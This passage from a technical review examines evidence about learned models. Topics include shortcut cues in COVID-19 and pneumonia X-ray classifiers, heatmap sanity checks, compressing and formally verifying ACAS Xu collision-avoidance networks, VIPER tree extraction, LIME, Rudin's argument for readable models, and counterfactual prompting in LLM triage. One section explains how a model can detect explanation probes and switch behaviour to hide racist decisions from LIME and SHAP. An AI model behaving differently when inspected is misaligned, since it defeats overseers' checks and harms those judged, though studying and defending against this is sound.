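| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 | 90 of 144 |
| 240 pixels, after cropping and evening out contrast | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 59 of 144 |

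Despite the high AUCs, the last column shows that the network assigned only 41% to 63% of the COVID-19 images correctly when it had four collections to choose from. Maguolo and Nanni attribute the AUCs mainly to the other collections, whose images the network seldom mistook for COVID-19. They also regard the results as a minimum, because the black square hides clues to the source as well as signs of disease.

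In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni left one negative collection out of training and used it for testing. With the lungs covered, a fair test would give an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 with NIH left out, 0.62 with CheXpert left out and 0.36 with Kaggle left out. An AUC of 0.36 is as strong a sign of a source clue as 0.64, because reversing the network's answers would turn one into the other. The network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. They suggest that it had learned the features of the two negative collections in its training data and assigned everything else to COVID-19. Such a network could give many false alarms at a hospital whose X-rays look different from those collections.

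Maguolo and Nanni showed that a shortcut was available, but they trained their own networks and did not test whether any published classifier used it. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, did the opposite and gave a network only the lung region. It reached 91.5% accuracy, the lowest of their three set-ups, though they considered it the most explainable. The lower accuracy could mean that they had removed shortcuts, useful context or both. Even the lung region can reveal an image's source, because a scanner's contrast and sharpness affect the whole image.

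### Moving a marker from one X-ray to another

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined networks trained on uncovered images. They built their dataset in the usual way, with 408 positive images from the online repository and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The drop was the same for simpler networks and in a test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

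To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines (here, COVID-negative X-rays). The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, the diaphragm, and laterality markers (letters or tokens that show the patient's left or right side).

They then generated counterfactual X-rays with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks. One network turns negative images into ones that look positive, and the other does the reverse. Training penalises the pair if an image translated to the other class and back differs from the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The networks altered lung density, a genuine sign of disease, but often also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the translated images to the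 opposite class. Because the translation changes lungs, markers and borders together, this result cannot show which change mattered.

In a more specific test, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image. This is occlusion with a realistic replacement, since both images still look like X-rays. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

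| Change | Effect on the predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the marker from the negative one | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the marker from the positive one | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to its top corners | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

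A millionfold increase in the odds would raise a predicted probability of one in a million to about one half. The random patches show that the effect comes from the marker, not from pasting itself. However, the figures are for individual images, and a safety case would need the distribution over a whole test set.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that external tests can miss shortcuts. In both data sets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, a classifier could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test.

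### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how recognising the hospital where an X-ray was taken can help a classifier predict pneumonia. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

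A network trained to detect pneumonia on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images. The combined figure is higher because it also compares patients across hospitals. The pneumonia rates at the two hospitals imply that in about 73% of pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these pairs right. It ties on another 25%, which count as half, so its AUC is about 0.86 without using the image. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. On images from Indiana, where the network could not use the difference between the two hospitals, its AUC was 0.815.

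To vary the size of the clue, they then drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on images from familiar hospitals, and tended to do worse on those from Indiana, when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is clear at both extremes.

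A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens in the corner were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in its last convolutional layer were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. These regions are not independent clues, because they share some of the image information. Covering the token would still probably leave the hospital recognisable because, as with the two smoke sensors, hiding one source of information has little effect while another remains.

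A classifier for a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told portable X-rays from the two departments apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency images were stored in inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images.

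Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to detect the tube. It would pass tests on existing X-rays from many hospitals but miss patients who had not yet been treated.

### Shortcuts in later data

All of these networks are old (AlexNet dates from 2012), so their results cannot show whether a medical-imaging model of 2025 or 2026 uses similar shortcuts. Later work shows that some data still contain differences that a model could use as shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each test for one difference between positive and negative images. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

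One of the three was BIMCV, which also supplied the Spanish positive images that DeGrave and colleagues used. Their negative images came from a different repository, which may explain why their networks still found shortcuts. The detectives' result also covers only the differences they were built to detect, so a collection could still contain markers or other clues.

Performance can fall even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ended almost a year later. A shortcut could have caused the drop, but so could changes in the virus or the patients. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* reports recall above 98% in cross-validation on X-rays and CT scans from 19 countries.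 Pooling images from many countries does not remove a source shortcut if the positive and negative images come from different places. The developer of a current model would need to run the marker and hospital tests on that model and its data.

### Whether a heatmap depends on the network

An engineer who puts a heatmap into a safety case has to show that it reflects the network as well as the image. An edge detector outlines the ribs and heart on any X-ray, and the result can look like a sensible explanation although no classifier was involved. To catch such cases, Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). ("Saliency map" is another name for a heatmap of an input image.)

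In the parameter test, an engineer makes a heatmap, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and makes the heatmap again. The engineer can randomize the layers cumulatively, starting nearest the output, or randomize one layer at a time while the others keep their learned weights. If the heatmap hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned.

For a network that computes 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient map is (3, 1). If random weights turn the formula into −x₁ + 2x₂, the map becomes (−1, 2), so the gradient passes the test because its map changes with the weights. A method that returned the brightness of each input would give the same map both times and fail. A second test compares maps from the original network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients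 pass back through the layers, among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found insensitive to the model and its data.

Whether a method passes the test depends on the images, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, because their maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random one. An engineer should therefore run the test on images from the intended use, including when testing the LRP heatmaps that HUDD groups in driver monitoring.

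Researchers still use the randomisation test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps made before and after randomising the model's weights, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity shows that the maps depend on the weights, but a map can do that and still highlight the wrong region.

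### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps with the regions that radiologists outlined for ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists marked 668 test X-rays to provide the reference, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. They tested seven methods, including occlusion, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP. Grad-CAM generally did best. It uses gradients to combine the feature maps of a late layer into a coarse heatmap.

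Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference regions, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered, was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists. Its hit rate, which is how often the strongest point of the heatmap lay inside the reference region, was 29.4% worse. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings. It did worst on small or irregular shapes, partly because its maps have only 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, much wider than a thin tube.

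The classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's overlap for them was only 0.163. The classifier may have used something other than the devices, or it may have used them and Grad-CAM failed to show it. Saporta and colleagues note that their comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities. Even close agreement with radiologists would not show what the classifier used, because agreement measures plausibility.

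Another result shows that a plausible-looking heatmap may not mark the parts of an image that most influence the output. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that gradually reveals a chest X-ray in the order of a heatmap's scores and tracks how soon the classifier's prediction recovers. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random order (0.683), although its maps looked more focused than those of the best method, a variant of integrated gradients that scored 0.735. The paper advises caution with this measure, and a partly revealed X-ray is as unusual an input as one with a black square.

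### False reassurance and the replies to it

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021) argues that current explanation methods cannot support decisions about individual patients. It recommends rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to safety, and cautions against requiring explainability for deployment. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the understanding gained from after-the-fact explanations "ersatz". Like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a doctor may trust a wrong answer more because of a convincing heatmap.

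DeGrave and colleagues disagree and call explainable AI a prerequisite for deployment. Their main reason, which also counters the case for validation alone, is that a classifier relying on a shortcut such as patient sex or a chest tube can still do well when tested at another hospital. Saporta and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that heatmaps have helped developers understand models in general, but consider them too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

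These positions conflict less if doctors' use of heatmaps is separated from developers' use. The objection is strongest against a heatmap shown to a doctor who has minutes to decide and no way to check it. A developer can treat the same map as a suggestion and test it, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers. As with error clusters, the evidence in the safety case would then come from the test. Validation at several hospitals would still be necessary, because an occlusion test does not measure how often the classifier is wrong.

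### Claims that an occlusion result can support

If covering a region changes the classifier's output, and covering random patches of the same size does not, an engineer can claim that the output on the tested images depends on that region. If the region is a laterality marker, this result refutes the claim that the classifier uses only signs of disease. But covering the lungs can't show that the classifier uses signs of disease, because the output may depend on the lungs' contrast or sharpness. To show that, the engineer would also have to vary the signs of disease while keeping the image style constant.

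If covering a region leaves the output unchanged, an engineer can claim only that the classifier did not need that region while the rest of the image was visible. To support a broader claim about markers, the engineer should cover all the markers, text and borders together, and repeat the test with more than one replacement. If a classifier still reports COVID-19 after the engineer replaces the lungs with those of a healthy patient, the test has exposed a fault, because the result did not depend on signs of disease in the lungs.

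The number of images also limits any claim that covering the markers has no effect. If covering them changes the diagnosis in none of 300 randomly chosen X-rays, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that it would change the diagnosis in fewer than about 1% of such images, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one change in 95 out of 100 samples of that size. The claim holds only for the hospitals and scanners that supplied the sample, so the engineer would have to repeat the test after a hospital bought a new scanner.

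## Smaller models that can be checked in aircraft collision avoidance

An occlusion test covers only the images an engineer tries, but if a model is small enough, an engineer can sometimes prove a claim about every input in a range. Safety engineers use small models either to replace a larger model in operation or to help people understand a larger one that stays in operation.

Suppose engineers train a small model to imitate a large one that steers an aircraft. The safety argument depends on which model then controls the aircraft. If the small model takes over, its errors affect the aircraft, and engineers can test and verify it directly, using the large model only as a standard of comparison. If the large model keeps control, a proof about the small one applies to the aircraft only if engineers also show that the two models agree wherever the proof matters.

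The word "surrogate" covers both uses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reviews engineering work in which a surrogate is a fast stand-in for a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues warn that these surrogates hide how the inputs affect the result, and recommend applying explanation methods to them. In automated driving, Kuznietsov and colleagues list interpretable surrogates, the second use, among five ways that explanation methods contribute to safety.

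### A table of 600 million scores

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that warn of possible mid-air collisions and recommend manoeuvres. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, chooses between five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second) and a strong left or right turn (3° per second). It looks up a score for each advisory in a table and issues the advisory with the best score.

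*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table and efforts to shrink it. Seven quantities identify a row: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping rows where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, which left 120 million rows with five scores each, or over 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware could store that, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. A version under 120 megabytes would be small enough for older avionics.

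| Representation | Storage | Root-mean-square error of the scores | Rows with a different advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Over 2 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Linear formula | Not reported | 17.9 | Not reported |
| Decision trees | Up to 100 MB | Over 3.0 | Over 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 0.923 | 2.02% |

The linear formula's error is about as large as the standard deviation of the scores, so it does no better than always predicting the average. The network's 2.02% still amounts to about 2.4 million rows.

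Many rows of the table have two advisories with nearly equal scores, so a small error in the network's scores can change which advisory ranks first. To make such changes less common, Julian and colleagues increased the training penalty whenever the network scored the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. The network then reproduced 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74% when trained with ordinary squared error.

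The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time, so the system is about as fast as the table.

### Why a close imitation was less safe

On plots of the advisories, the small networks matched the table well. Julian and colleagues then simulated 10 million encounters, with these results:

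| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters in which the advised turn changed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 4.75% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.56 | 4.35% |
| After also training for in-flight adjustments | 1.45 | 3.14% |

The first version had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a sudden jump in the table's scores. The table adds a penalty to "clear of conflict" if an alert is active and the projected paths pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Networks represent such jumps poorly, and trying to fit this one also made scores elsewhere less accurate. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it afterwards with a formula.

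The other cause involved the adjustments that the rest of ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The new training penalty had widened the gap between the scores of the best and next-best advisories, so adjustments that would have changed the table's choice often did not change the network's. Comparing advisories row by row could not have revealed this, because the system also depends on the size of the gaps.

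The final version had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, though the difference may be due to chance. It still reversed its turns more often.

Compression also made the system harder to inspect. An engineer who finds a wrong advisory in the table can look up its row and correct the five scores without touching any other row, even though nobody can take in all 120 million rows at once. Changing one weight in a network can alter advisories in many unrelated encounters. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from their large network, the advisories changed in scattered places. Distillation, in which developers train a small language model on the outputs of a large one, likewise produces a model that takes less computation to run but whose logic is no easier for people to read.

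### Proofs about the networks

Simulation cannot rule out a dangerous advisory somewhere between the tested encounters, because distance, angle and speed vary continuously. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that can rule one out, and applies it to a prototype of the 45 networks. Each network has 300 internal units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into 0.

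Reluplex searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole range of inputs. For example, a toy network might take only the distance d to an intruder, in kilometres. It scores turning as A = max(0, 4 − d) and staying on course as B = max(0, d − 6), and it issues a turn only if A is greater than B. The property to check is that it issues a turn at every distance up to 3 km.

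1. A violation would be a distance between 0 and 3 at which A is no greater than B.
2. In this range, 4 − d is between 1 and 4. It is always positive, so A is at least 1.
3. d − 6 is between −6 and −3. It is always negative, so B is 0.
4. A violation would need A to be 0 or less, which is impossible. The property holds at every distance in the range.

If the engineers extend the range to 5 km, 4 − d can be positive or negative, so they have to examine the two cases separately. In the negative case both scores are 0, so the network does not issue a turn at 4.5 km, which makes that distance a counterexample.

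Checking every combination of cases for 300 ReLUs would mean examining 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoids most of this work. It starts with values that may be inconsistent and repairs them step by step, splitting a ReLU into two cases only after five failed repairs. Each split narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

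In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory. The table shows seven of the ten main properties. Reluplex proved the other three, each of which concerned a single network.

| Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
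| Distant and much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
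| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated |

Across all ten properties, there were 171 checks, which produced 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of the second property because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. In a safety case, engineers would have to revise the property and give their reasons, because accepting the violations relaxes it after the result is known. The remaining violation took 11 hours to find. It confirmed that the network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

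Each proof covers only the range of inputs stated in its property, which limits its value. The proof for the approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying towards each other at more than 960 feet per second each. If they were at the same altitude, they would collide in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3° per second to help. The property also doesn't specify which way to turn. A safety case would need a proof that covers much greater distances, where there is still time to act.

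Katz and colleagues note that their program uses rounded arithmetic, so it does not fully guarantee its results. The proofs also cover only the scores of single networks, whereas ACAS Xu averages scores over several possible positions of the intruder and adjusts them before it issues an advisory. To show that an aircraft following the advisories avoids a collision, engineers would need a model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work.

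### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

A decision tree is easier to verify than a network because it consists of simple comparisons, such as "is the distance below 3 km?" Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train trees to imitate networks that control games and simulated machines. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each state and the network's action in it.
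2. VIPER draws a training sample from these records, with states where a wrong action costs more appearing more often, and fits a tree to the sample.
3. The tree plays the next games. VIPER records the states it reaches, along with the action the network would have taken in each.
4. VIPER adds these records to the earlier ones and repeats steps 2 and 3. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The third step is necessary because a tree's mistakes take it into states that the network never reaches, and it has to learn how to recover from them. The sampling weight in the second step is

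$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first and the network acts from then on. The weight is therefore the future reward lost by taking the worst possible action in state s.

Suppose an aircraft in open sky can expect a reward of 100 with the best action and 99 with the worst, because a needless turn wastes a little fuel. The weight is the difference between the two rewards, which is 1. With an intruder close by, the worst action leads to a collision and a reward of 0, so the weight is 100. If 0.5% of the recorded states have an intruder close by, sampling in proportion to weight makes them 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.995), or about a third, of the training sample. A tree with few branches will then use some of them for encounters instead of using them all for open sky.

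Bastani and colleagues prove that judging policies only by how often they agree with the best policy can favour the wrong one. In a version of their example with 300 time steps, a corridor has a reward of 299.5 at its right end and a reward of 300 behind a side door near its left end. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left disagrees with it in only one state, or 0.3% of the time, but misses the door and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the best policy 99.7% of the time but earns 299.5.

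The extracted trees performed as follows:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward, tree / network | Verified property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 / 21 | How far a state can change before the action does, at five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 / 250 | The paddle never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 / 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
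| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 / 4,189 | None |

Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. Verifying the 769-node tree took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, used on a neural network at the same five states, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of them and produced no answer within an hour on the fifth.

The simplified Pong tree had a perfect score in its test games, but the verifier found a flaw. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree, then proved that the repaired tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with at least a minimum vertical speed. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the flaw.

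The original network did not have this flaw, although it may have others. The repair and the proof apply to the system in operation only if the tree replaces the network. If the network stays in use, the engineers have repaired a flaw that it never had, and the proof does not cover the network.

A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's deep trees, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they are also larger than their performance requires. Bastani and colleagues did not test VIPER on ACAS Xu. Julian and colleagues tried other decision trees on ACAS Xu, and these did much worse than the network. However, those trees were trained without extra weight on dangerous encounters, so VIPER might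 narrow the gap.

### How high fidelity can hide dangerous disagreements

When a surrogate only explains a model, the safety argument depends on the surrogate's fidelity. Suppose engineers compare a surrogate decision tree with the network it explains in 10,000 test states, of which 50 are hazardous. The tree matches the network's output in 99% of the states, but the 100 states where it doesn't could include all 50 hazardous ones.

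If F is the overall agreement and h is the share of hazardous states, the agreement in hazardous states is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-F}{h}$$

With F = 0.99 and h = 0.005, this gives −1, so it guarantees no agreement in the hazardous states. Guaranteeing 90% agreement there would require overall agreement of 99.95%. The compression of the ACAS Xu table shows a milder form of this pattern. The large network agreed with the table in about 98% of all rows, but in only 90 to 94% of those where the advisory is a turn.

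Engineers should therefore measure fidelity separately in hazardous states. As with the 300 X-rays, finding no disagreement in 300 randomly chosen hazardous states would show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate in such states is below about 1%. Engineers would have to draw about 60,000 states at random from ordinary operation to find 300 hazardous ones, so generating hazardous states deliberately takes less work. The 1% limit then applies only to the kinds of hazard they generate.

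### Local surrogates and how to mislead them

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) avoids the problem of imitating a whole model by imitating it only near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the method. LIME creates altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

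Here f is the model, g is the simple formula, and π gives more weight to copies z that are close to the original input x. LIME also limits the number of features in the formula so a person can read it.

The result depends on which distances count as close. In the toy network for Reluplex, the turning score is max(0, 4 − d). At a distance of 3 km, a line fitted to the scores at 2, 3 and 4 km has a slope of −1, so each extra kilometre lowers the score by 1. A line fitted with equal weights to every whole kilometre from 0 to 6 has a slope of −0.71. At 5 km, a narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of 0, as it did for the fire alarm above its cap. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations.

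LIME can still expose shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow as a clue it might be using. After they saw the regions LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 named snow. In a separate test on models that used at most ten words per text, LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average, which is direct evidence that its explanations are faithful for simple models.

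Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show that a model's developer can control such explanations. LIME's altered copies often look unlike real data, because it changes each feature without regard to the others. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these copies and combined two classifiers:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

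In one experiment, Slack and colleagues used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The classifier f decided purely by race, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. Real defendants received racist decisions, but LIME ran mostly on altered records and so described ψ. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP marked race as important for any test case. Software in some diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

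This attack requires a developer who intends to deceive, so it is a greater concern when a manufacturer buys a finished model than when it trains its own. But as with occlusion, an honest model may also behave differently on altered inputs because they are unusual. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. A simpler check is to compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on real, unaltered records. In the Florida example, a formula based on the invented feature would predict the racist decisions poorly.

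### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should start with models people can read. If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users cannot tell which ones. Engineers who find a fault must examine both the model and the explanation.

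A simpler model can match a network's outputs perfectly and still not explain it faithfully. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Aviation could have the same problem. If all test intruders fly at similar speeds, a decision tree based on distance could match a network that uses time to collision. The two would disagree when a much faster aircraft approached.

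Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. On data with meaningful features, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. A model with three rules, based on age and past offences, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her later proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

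One reply is that simple models are sometimes less accurate. For ACAS Xu, decision trees 40 times the size of the network got three times as many advisories wrong, even though the system has only seven inputs, all with a clear meaning, and Rudin expects simple models to do well on such data. The ventilator network also beat logistic regression, though the reported AUCs may overstate the difference. Neither comparison meets Rudin's standard of proof, because each tested only a few standard alternatives.

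Ribeiro and colleagues had taken a different view two years before Rudin, arguing that explanation methods should work on any model because many of the best models are not readable and developers need to compare them all. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for camera images, but argues that developers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a stated purpose. This answers Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations only if engineers can measure the errors where they matter.

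Reluplex can instead prove a property of an opaque network without explaining how the network works. This is enough if the requirement is a precise statement about inputs and outputs, such as "never issue 'clear of conflict' in this range". But as with any formal verification, someone has to state the property first, and aviation guidance, covered in the section on standards and regulators, also calls for explainability.

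For ACAS Xu, Rudin's approach would mean keeping the table. Its rows are readable, and the main obstacle is the cost of certifying hardware with more than 2 gigabytes of storage. A developer who chooses the networks saves that cost but must verify 45 of them and repeat the proofs each time one is retrained.

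## Changing one detail of the prompt in medical triage by language models

Reluplex could prove properties of the collision-avoidance networks because each network has only 300 ReLUs and takes a few numbers as input. A large language model has billions of parameters and accepts any text, so engineers have to test it on examples. One use that needs such tests is triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. People already describe their symptoms to chatbots and ask whether to see a doctor. The main hazard is under-triage, where the model tells a patient who needs emergency care to wait. Over-triage is also a hazard because it fills emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home.

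A triage model should respond to a patient's symptoms, not to spelling or income. Counterfactual prompting tests this by changing one such detail and comparing the answers.

### An experiment on pairs of prompts

1. Write a case and fix its clinical facts.
2. Copy it and change one element, such as the patient's sex.
3. Run both versions several times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Convert every reply into a triage level, then count how often the level differs within a pair and in which direction.
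5. Run the original prompt again, count how often its level changes, and subtract this from the result.

The last step is necessary because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always pick the most probable word, the same prompt can produce different answers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, therefore ran 500 cases twice at temperature 0 to measure this variation. These runs used a different hosting service from the main test of the same model, so the measured variation may not match that in the main results.

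*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* attributes any difference in diagnosis between the two prompts in a pair to the demographic change. For a single pair, this inference holds only if the model would have given the same diagnosis twice for the unchanged prompt.

In an invented example with 200 cases, an engineer adds the sentence "My sister says it's nothing" to each message and compares the triage levels with those for the original messages. The engineer also reruns the originals.

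| | Less urgent | More urgent | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence added | 18 | 4 | 178 |
| Original rerun | 5 | 5 | 190 |

1. The added sentence changed 22 of 200 levels, or 11%. The rerun changed 10, or 5%. The excess is 6 percentage points.
2. The net shift towards less urgent care is (18 − 4) / 200, or 7 points. For the rerun it is (5 − 5) / 200, or 0, so the full 7 points remain after subtraction.
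3. If each of the 22 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4% of the time.
4. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points.

The net shift in triage levels matters more for safety than the total number of changes. An edit that moved 11 patients up and 11 down would also change 11% of the levels, but it would not make under-triage more common overall. Running each version of the prompt only once can also miss an effect. If the original prompt produces "go to the emergency department" in 90% of runs and the edited prompt does so in 60%, a single pair of runs will often show no change.

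### Patient backgrounds in emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency-department cases. They gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and kept the clinical details identical, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment. The table combines Mount Sinai's account with figures from *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

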